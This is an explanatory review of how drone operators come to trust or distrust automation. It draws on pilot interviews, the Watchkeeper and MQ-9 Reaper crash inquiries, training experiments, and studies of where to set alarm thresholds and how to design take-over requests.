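In interviews, pilots mentioned displays most often (215 times), followed by what the drone was doing (197), how well the technology produced and presented information (131) and monitoring the system (107). These counts are approximate, because two researchers who coded a sample of the interviews agreed only moderately. The study also doesn't establish what pilots look at first, because the researchers did not track the pilots' eyes.

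Several complaints were about faults that develop slowly. Displays tended to show the latest value without its history, and a warning appeared only when the value crossed a threshold. On the airfield patrol, a battery that drains slightly too fast might look normal at every glance until the alert sounds. Checking more often wouldn't help much unless the operator remembered the earlier readings.

The pilots also said that constant monitoring was tiring, and that their monitoring could drop off but picked up quickly once something happened. This fits the student experiments on fatigue, and suggests that a visible problem can restore a pilot's attention however much they trusted the automation beforehand. A fault that produces no visible sign until it is too late can't restore their attention in time.

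### What makes pilots doubt the drone

Grindley and Phillips's team also counted the topics that pilots connected with higher or lower trust. The table leaves out any count of three or fewer.

| Topic | Mentions linked to higher trust | Mentions linked to lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Direct past experience | 14 | – |
| Knowing, or not knowing, how the system works | 6 | 17 |
| What the drone is doing | 11 | 16 |
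| How the technology produces and presents information | – | 14 |
| Displays | 6 | 10 |
| Missing information | – | 9 |
| Taking control or adjusting the system | – | 7 |

Pilots mostly doubted the drone when they didn't understand what it was doing. One pilot, when asked whether they had trusted the aircraft during an event, answered, "I'd say no, because I don't know what it's doing". Another lost trust because a warning didn't appear when it should have. Pilots kept more of their trust, even during a failure, if they could see that the drone was still flying normally or knew what its emergency procedures would do.

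In these accounts, poor awareness leads to distrust, the reverse of the idea that distrust makes operators more aware. Both could happen in turn if a confused pilot becomes suspicious, checks the displays and works out what is going on. Some pilots described in interviews how they regained trust once they understood a fault. But the pilots were recalling events that ended well, so the sample probably favours cases in which they worked out the problem.

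Pilots also responded differently when they doubted the automation. One described an "urge" to take control when a speed or height hold seemed to do the opposite of what they had asked. Another suspected that the drone was getting bad sensor data, so they left the automation on and added airspeed as a safety margin. Some pilots' drones could not be flown by hand, so their continued use of the automation is little evidence of how much they trusted it.

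### Experience in the cockpit and in the field

Drone operators with experience flying crewed aircraft seem to trust drones less than other operators do. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators online. Those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drones as significantly less trustworthy than those with fewer hours. The two groups did not differ in their general tendency to trust automation.

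People with experience in crewed aircraft may have given lower ratings because they miss the sound and motion of those aircraft. One pilot in the earlier interviews pointed out that information from a drone passes through a series of computers before it reaches the screen. However, people with a crewed background may also fly different drones or have seen more failures. The survey didn't test whether their lower ratings were justified or whether they monitored more closely.

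For *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, the same research group (Parnell, Fischer and colleagues) interviewed a smaller sample of six operators from universities, industry and the military. They also found that past experience mattered to trust.

Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, interviewed six people who had operated drones in the Lithuanian military. They spoke mostly positively about their trust, but their trust varied with the weather, the stability of the radio and video links, and the distance to the drone. It fell most in unexpected, critical situations. Some lost trust when equipment did not perform as the manufacturer had promised, but knowing that a drone had a built-in procedure for a lost signal made them more confident.

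The main finding complicates the idea that distrust improves awareness. If trust falls mostly in emergencies, operators become suspicious when they have the least time to check anything. Slight suspicion on an ordinary flight, before a fault is obvious, would be more useful. But a sample of six people, recruited partly through one another's recommendations, can't show how common this pattern is, and Navickienė did not measure their monitoring.

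### Trusting the software to land in fog

In November 2015, the British Army lost a Watchkeeper, a half-tonne surveillance drone, at Boscombe Down airfield in southern England. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reports that the flight was a training exercise for a recently qualified pilot and payload operator. Fog covered the airfield, and the captain and the officer who authorised the flight saw this as a chance to show them how the system worked in bad weather and to build their confidence in it.

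The ground radar that normally guides landings was not working when the crew brought the drone back, so the drone used satellite navigation. Visibility was 200 metres and the cloud base was below 100 feet. The crew switched off one automatic check, as their reference cards instructed, because cloud could trigger false warnings that the drone was too close to the ground.

The drone abandoned two approaches and displayed the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" both times. After the first, the crew commanded another landing attempt, but the drone flew towards the start of its recovery route instead, and they aborted manually. After the second, they discussed the problem with the authorising officer and selected Master Override, which made the drone continue despite any faults it detected, unless the crew aborted.

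About a minute into the final approach, 23 feet above the runway, the tail surfaces moved and the drone pitched down by 35 degrees. It hit the runway about 100 metres short of the planned touchdown point.

According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the official report blamed the software's design. The Defence Safety Authority's description of the landing system suggests how the design could have caused the crash. The wheels had no switch to detect a landing, so the flight computer inferred one from changes in acceleration and rotation. It normally checked for these only within one metre of the runway, but under Master Override it started checking at 20 metres if the laser altimeters failed or disagreed. Once it registered a landing, it used the tail to push the nose wheel onto the ground. The movement at 23 feet (seven metres) is what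 we would expect if the computer had registered a landing in mid-air.

The crew trusted the landing software too much, because it could not land the drone safely with its protections switched off, but also too little, because they overruled a function that had twice aborted the landing. A single rating of their trust in "the Watchkeeper" would not show both problems. It is also unclear whether they neglected any raw data, since nobody could see the approach through the fog and the drone was about a second from the ground once its nose dropped.

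### Overriding automation that was working

Another Watchkeeper crashed in June 2018 because its pilot stopped an automatic manoeuvre that would have saved it. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* summarises the official findings. During a test flight in Wales, the drone touched down beyond its planned landing point and veered right. Its computer did not detect the landing and aborted it near the end of the runway, so the engine powered up and the drone climbed. At 40 feet, the pilot cut the engine, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

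The investigators concluded that cutting the engine caused the accident, and that the drone would have completed its go-around if the crew had done nothing. The published summary doesn't explain what the pilot believed. The drone must have looked out of control after it landed long, swerved and took off again without an order. The computer had made a mistake about the landing, so the pilot may have been right to doubt the landing function, though wrong to stop the go-around.

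A US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper crashed in Nevada in June 2016 after a routine handover between crews. Air Force Times' *Air Force pilots checklist distraction led to Reaper crash* reports that one crew flew the aircraft up to 8,500 feet and passed control to another, whose pilot set the power too low for level flight.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash*, the new pilot mistook the aircraft's climb to a preprogrammed altitude for a malfunction. The pilot switched to the landing configuration to turn off the autopilot, but this also disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft stalled moments later. The pilot was busy with the handover checklist and missed the warnings on the display, then added power when the sensor operator pointed out the stall. The aircraft spiralled into the ground.

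This was a failure of comprehension, since the pilot saw the climb but did not know why it was happening. The pilot doubted the autopilot but did not watch the aircraft more closely as a result. After taking over a job from the automation, the pilot went back to the checklist. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, as the pilot had 767 hours on the MQ-9 and 451 hours as an instructor.

Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Released* attributes the accident to the pilot's poor prioritisation of checklist tasks and failure to notice warnings. This reasonably describes the end of the sequence, but the pilot would not have needed to fly by hand if they had understood the climb.

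### Silence, and a sudden return of control

The closest case to an omission error is a Reaper lost in 2015 after an engine bearing failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of Warning Signal Contributed to 2015 Reaper Crash* reports that the display showed abnormally high oil pressure, but no alarm sounded and the crew did not notice. Other crews also missed the signs when investigators had them re-create the conditions.

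The re-creation is unusually helpful because it serves as a rough comparison group, making it less likely that the original crew was exceptionally careless or tired. Trust in the automation could still be a cause, since all the crews may have been used to waiting for an alarm. But a display that makes a dangerous reading hard to spot would produce the same result even in crews who didn't trust the automation.

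A crew can also be unprepared when automation hands control back. The U.S. Air Force investigated an MQ-9 accident of this kind in August 2023. The drone lost the signal from its ground station as it touched down, then took off again. Six seconds after take-off, the signal returned and control passed automatically to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle. The engine dropped to idle, and within four seconds the drone stalled. Seven seconds after that, the pilot pushed the throttle fully forward but also pulled the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse.

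The investigating officer named two causes: the loss of the signal, and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure and check the throttle. The crew had only four seconds to realise that they had regained control and that the throttle, which they had set for landing, was now controlling an aircraft in flight. A crew could miss this in so short a time without trusting the automation too much.

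### When an organisation encourages trust

Operators can come to trust a system through training and colleagues as well as through using it. In Guo and Yang's model, training and colleagues would change the starting values, so a new operator could have high trust before seeing the system succeed. The Watchkeeper training flight in fog shows how an organisation might try to build this trust.

A more serious example comes from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, criticised a culture of trusting the system without question.

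A crew member in such a unit might have private doubts and still fire, because the training requires it and a delay could be fatal if the missile is real. A trust questionnaire would miss much of this problem. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, similarly argue that the effects of automation in nuclear operations depend partly on training and operator culture.

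Organisations may also promote trust in a system without knowing whether that trust is justified. After a Watchkeeper crash in March 2017, Lieutenant General Felton of the UK's Defence Safety Authority wrote that the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, Thales, had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the drone, according to Janes. Operators can hardly judge how far to trust a system if the people who supply and certify it don't fully understand its limits.

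### Why accident reports can't settle the causal question

Knowing how a flight ended makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. The crew of the Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down did not know that a third approach would end in a crash, and the weather was not forecast to improve much. In hindsight, it may seem that they should have kept the aircraft in the air while they worked out what the caution meant, because it had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five.

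Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that investigators of the February 2024 crash used a simulator to show that the pilot could probably have prevented it by adjusting the throttle within 18 seconds of taking manual control. They judged it reasonable to expect a pilot to analyse the situation and respond in that time. The simulator can establish how long the aircraft remained recoverable, but not whether a typical pilot would have found the problem in 18 seconds. Investigators could find that out by testing pilots who didn't know what was about to fail.

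Accident reports also don't show how often crews behave the same way on uneventful flights. Suppose investigators find that in eight of ten crashes, the crew had not checked an important gauge for ten minutes. If crews also leave the gauge unchecked for that long on 80 per cent of safe flights, the neglect is no more common before a crash. If they do so on 40 per cent of safe flights, the odds of neglect are six times as high before a crash (8 to 2) as on a safe flight (4 to 6). Investigators usually have only the figure for crashes.

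Accident investigations also miss cases where a pilot correctly takes over from a faulty autopilot and lands, or distrusts a working autopilot but leaves it on. The interviews by Grindley and Phillips's team have the opposite bias, because they excluded crashes. Even together, the two sources don't show how often each kind of event occurs.

Labels for a pilot's behaviour can also depend on the outcome. If the Watchkeeper had landed safely in the fog, selecting Master Override might have looked like a sensible response to an oversensitive safeguard. Failing to cut the engine of the drone in Wales might have looked like complacency if it had swerved into a building during its go-around. Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from missed failures is stronger here, because investigators start from an accident. Air Force Times' *Investigators pilot overconfidence led to Reaper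 crash in Afghanistan* (2017) applies the label "overconfidence" to a pilot who set the power too low while practising an engine-failure landing, but the label doesn't distinguish trust in the aircraft from the pilot's trust in their own flying.

The Watchkeeper inquiry defined a causal factor as one that led directly to the accident, alone or in combination with others, and a contributory factor as one that made it more likely. Under that definition, the engine cut in Wales was a causal factor. That finding helps explain one accident, but it doesn't show that distrustful pilots crash more drones, or that the pilot's distrust mattered more than the computer's failure to register the landing.

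Outsiders may not be able to check such judgements either. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on the Welsh crash, it removed technical details about the contractor's system and processes on commercial grounds. Those details could matter a great deal in working out what the crew could have known.

Routine flight logs would help more than further accident reports. They could show how often crews select Master Override and land safely. If the control station also recorded where operators look, the logs could show how long gauges go unchecked on ordinary flights. Researchers would still need to ask crews how much they trust the aircraft before any accident, because losing an aircraft biases a pilot's account of how much they trusted it beforehand.

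## Which training and task designs keep trust in line with reliability?

An operator with well-calibrated trust checks the automation most where and when it is likely to fail. On the airfield patrol, that could mean leaving the autopilot alone on most evenings but comparing the battery estimate with the gauges whenever the wind is strong. An operator given only a general warning that the software makes mistakes doesn't know which function to check, or when.

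Operators can find more errors with the same number of checks if they check most often when the automation is least reliable. As a hypothetical example, suppose a drone's battery estimate is wrong in one in 20 ten-minute intervals when the wind is strong and one in 1,000 when it is calm, and a tenth of all intervals are windy. A thousand intervals then contain about six errors, five of them in strong wind. An operator who makes 200 checks, each with a 90 per cent chance of finding an error if there is one, would find about one error by spreading the checks evenly, but four or five by checking all 100 windy intervals and using the other 100 checks on calm ones.

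Trainers and designers can encourage such checks in several ways, but a method that improves one measure may not improve another. Operators may report trust that better matches the system's reliability without changing what they check, or they may check more and still believe a wrong diagnosis.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Seeing automation fail during training seems to affect people more than hearing that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also click to see tank levels, gas flows and other raw data.

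The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for half the students but missed two of the ten for the rest, who got feedback to make sure they noticed the misses. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed one. The results cover 23 students.

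| Measure | Warning only | Warning and experience of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for raw data per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant data checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

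The training made students check more when the system was silent, and it greatly reduced omission errors the first time the system missed a fault. Judging from the percentages, about two of the eleven people with this training overlooked that fault, compared with eight of ten in the other group. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is uncertain, though chance is an unlikely explanation.

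The students who had only heard a warning had caught up by the second miss. They apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. On a real patrol, the first missed fault could lead to the loss of the aircraft, so it is better for operators to learn this in a simulator. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) similarly found that automation failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did.

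The training did not reduce commission errors, however. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the raw data more when the aid gave no alert. A drone operator who has practised with a battery monitor that misses faults may therefore be no better at questioning a false report of a person by the fence. Training would need to include both missed faults and false reports.

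Bahner and colleagues conclude from their Berlin experiment that people can judge an aid's functions separately, whereas in other experiments distrust of one drone spread to others. But the Berlin experiment didn't measure trust, and students who had practised finding faults while the aid was silent may simply have kept checking out of habit. The practical advice is the same either way, but if habit explains the result, it is weak evidence of calibrated trust.

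More checking also wouldn't have prevented every error. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to reject it. They may have misunderstood the data or explained them away. Practice at interpreting the gauges might help these students more than another reminder to check them.

### How many failures should trainees see?

Seeing faults during training can also make operators check too much. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, an operator who had seen no faults should stop checking after 88 intervals. If the operator has seen k faults in n intervals, the estimated chance of a fault in the next interval is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Under the same assumptions as before, two faults during training would make checking worthwhile until n = 268.

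Those extra checks are useful if the real software fails about as often as the training version. But trainers have to stage failures far more often than they normally happen, or trainees would never see one. If real faults are very rare, an operator who expects them as often as in training will waste a lot of attention on checks. Trainers could reduce this problem by telling trainees the real failure rate and staging failures in the conditions that cause them, such as a battery error in a gale.

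The Berlin students took the test on the same day they trained with the aid, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. The experiment measured checking and errors but did not test situational awareness directly. The students had two other tasks, but these were much simpler than watching video from a moving drone.

### A drone experiment with a different result

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest drone experiment, though it isn't a replication. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone on five 40-minute missions to photograph targets. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, and a pilot they believed was a computer program. The pilot was actually a researcher in another room.

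Ten teams received training meant to calibrate their trust. The researchers told them that the program acting as pilot was still in development, made mistakes and sometimes needed repeated messages. During practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted participants to send their message again. Another ten teams practised with a pilot who shared and requested information earlier than usual, to encourage them to do the same. The remaining teams received basic training.

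The later missions included failures of the equipment and of the pilot program. In one, a simulated hijacker flew the drone towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot sent messages that it was on course. Someone had to notice the contradiction and report it, much as a patrol operator has to notice when the status line doesn't match the signal gauge.

Teams with the trust training reported more trust in the pilot after the fifth mission than either of the other groups, but they were no better than teams with basic training at overcoming its failures. Teams that had practised with the more communicative pilot overcame more failures and photographed targets more efficiently than teams with basic training.

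Higher trust after several failures isn't necessarily better calibrated. The warning may have helped participants see the failures as normal for an unfinished program, but it may also have made them too forgiving. A longer trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups, and Johnson and colleagues did not report how often participants checked the drone's position. The training changed one measure of trust but did not detectably improve performance.

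The communication training is more promising because it taught people something to do. But it made no significant difference for equipment failures, where the researchers had expected it to help, and each group had only ten teams. Its benefit for failures of the pilot program needs another test.

### Where to set the alarm

Designers can also guide operators' checks by changing how much evidence is needed to trigger an alarm. Lowering this threshold reduces missed faults but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires better sensors or software.

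Suppose the battery monitor turns its readings into a score. The scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when nothing is wrong and on 3 when there is a fault. If one interval in every hundred has a fault, 10,000 intervals would give these results:

| Score needed to trigger the alarm | Faults missed (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
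|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,571 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 225 | 27% |
| 3 | 50 | 13 | 79% |

A designer who considers only the damage from a crash will choose the lowest alarm threshold. That makes sense if operators respond to every alarm, but false alarms can make them slow to look, as happened with busy pilots in simulated drone flights by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues. With the highest threshold, operators have good reason to respond to alarms at once, but they must also look for the half of all faults that trigger no alarm. The best setting therefore depends partly on whether the operator has time to check the gauges unprompted.

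### Alerts with more than one level

A likelihood alert shows how probable a fault is, not just whether the score has passed a threshold. The battery monitor could display "possible fault" for scores between 1 and 3 and "probable fault" for scores above 3. With the same figures, 79 per cent of "probable fault" alerts would be genuine, compared with 3 per cent of "possible fault" alerts.

A weak alert would mean only a three per cent chance of a fault, but that is about a hundred times the chance during silence. The operator should therefore read the gauge when they have a moment, without turning the drone for home. A strong alert would justify dropping other work. If a "possible fault" turns out to be nothing, the operator could still regard it as a fair warning, so it might damage trust less than a false alarm.

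The drawback is frequent interruption. If each interval lasts ten minutes, this monitor would give about one alert an hour, and eight such monitors would give one every seven or eight minutes. Operators might learn to ignore the weaker alerts, which account for almost half of the faults in the example, and likelihood alerts help only if people keep making that quick check.

The evidence is less encouraging than the theory. In a dissertation, Colcombe found that people did worse on concurrent tracking and working memory tasks when their aids gave more false alarms. Likelihood alerts did not offset the harm from a lower alert threshold. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots tracked better as they complied with alerts less, which suggests that false alarms disrupt other work mainly when people keep responding to them.

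Likelihood alerts also can't help with a fault that triggers no alert. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, noted that earlier comparisons of likelihood alerts with ordinary alarms had covered only automation prone to false alarms. For automation that tends to miss faults, it may be more useful to tell operators when they can't rely on the absence of an alert, for example when the wind is stronger than forecast, but this would need testing. Colcombe's results concern performance and don't establish whether likelihood alerts improve trust or awareness.

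### Asking for approval or acting alone

Software that needs approval before it acts prompts the operator to look first, but may not improve the decision. In Lin's four-drone simulation, requiring approval led students to open more of the pictures but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

Manzey and colleagues compared aids with three degrees of automation. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, but only users of the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. Leaving more of the work to operators may therefore preserve their ability to take over, but it may not make them more sceptical of bad advice.

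Giving people the final decision does not prevent every accident, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They contrast the US Army's Patriot, where policy favoured the system, with the US Navy's Aegis combat system, where it favoured human judgement. Their Aegis case includes harm from a bias against the automation. Telling operators to trust their own judgement, as a response to automation bias, can therefore lead them to trust the automation too little.

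### Supervising a ground vehicle with a drone's view

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested how requests for a decision affect operators. Thirty-three participants watched videos of a ground vehicle making deliveries, with a smaller picture showing the view from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. The vehicle stopped whenever it came to a possible obstacle, such as a parked truck or a stack of logs.

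On the "Autonomous" mission, the vehicle made every decision itself, and participants could only watch. On the "Assisted-Autonomous" mission, it sent a take-over request after stopping, and participants chose whether to let it continue by itself or take manual control. They never drove, because each video ended after the choice.

| Average rating | Autonomous | Assisted-Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
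| Responsibility for the outcome (1 to 7) | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| Mental demand (20-point scale) | 6.46 | 6.27 |
| Reliability of the system (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 4.66 |

Participants felt significantly more responsible when they made the decisions, but did not find the task more demanding. The difference in responsibility is unsurprising, since nobody could influence the outcome of the autonomous mission. The finding about demand may not apply to real operations, because each mission lasted about ten minutes and participants had no radio calls or other work to interrupt. Taking over also required one key press, whereas a real operator would then have to steer the vehicle.

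Participants rated the system as less reliable when it asked them for decisions, although the situations were the same. Andersson and Othman suggest two possible reasons: a request for help may have looked like a weakness, and participants never saw how the situation ended after they made their choice. A designer could therefore lower people's trust by adding requests without bringing it closer to the system's actual reliability, so lower ratings alone don't show that a design has worked.

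The experimenters also made the drone's information conflict with the ground vehicle's in half of the scenarios they analysed. The drone's picture showed a truck or logs across the route, but the ground vehicle's camera showed a clear path. When the vehicle prompted them for a decision, participants took over in 31.8 per cent of these cases and in 7.6 per cent of cases where the two views agreed.

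The path was clear in both cases, so participants never needed to take over, though doing so was a fairly sensible precaution for someone who couldn't tell which view was right. Participants didn't take significantly longer to decide when the views conflicted. However, a production error made a still picture from the drone appear several seconds before the request in most of the videos, so some people could have decided early.

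Participants rated the ground vehicle's information at 5.73 out of 7 for reliability and the drone's at 3.18, which makes sense because the drone's picture was older. Yet nearly 90 per cent of those who answered wanted to keep the drone's view, mostly because it helped them plan ahead. This is close to the trust designers should want, in which people use a source for what it does well but don't let it settle the final decision.

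Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference between the views, but they did not test this. In the first RoboLeader experiment, adding the age of a report undid most of the benefit of explaining a recommendation. Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, found that the most detailed display in a drone search task led to the most accurate but slowest decisions.

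The results don't support the thesis's conclusion that assisted autonomy, combined with drone images whose age is clear, gives operators the best conditions for situational awareness. Participants rated their own awareness only once, at the end, so the ratings can't show whether awareness differed between the two kinds of mission. The question meant to measure projection asked how easy it was to react, not what would happen next. The experiment found changes in participants' sense of responsibility and in perceived reliability, but it didn't establish that take-over requests improved awareness or led to better decisions.

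### Handing a task back for a while

Designers can also have the automation return a task to the operator at intervals. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a flight simulation where participants watched the engines while tracking a target and managing fuel. For one group, automation monitored the engines throughout. Other participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment before the automation resumed it. Afterwards, these participants detected significantly more automation failures than the first group.

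Doing the job by hand may remind people what normal readings look like and how quickly they change. It also makes them look at the raw data whether or not they trust the automation. But part of the benefit might have come from the change of activity waking up bored participants. Giving another group a different task for ten minutes would help separate these explanations. Participants got better at detecting failures, but that doesn't by itself show that their trust became better calibrated or that they understood the wider situation better.

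A manual task takes attention from everything else, so its timing matters. On the patrol, the software could prompt the operator to work out the battery reserve once an hour, but it should wait if they are on the radio or looking at a possible intruder. It should also give notice, because the Reaper crew whose aircraft returned control with the throttle at idle had only four seconds to realise what had happened.

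Operators may be able to check the software without taking over the whole task. The patrol software could briefly hide its battery estimate, ask the operator for their own and then show both. If the figures disagreed, the operator would have a reason to find out why. Agreement would justify a little more trust in the software, because the operator had checked it. This would take perhaps half a minute. Researchers could test the method by making the software's estimate wrong on some later patrols, without asking operators for their own, and counting how often they noticed.
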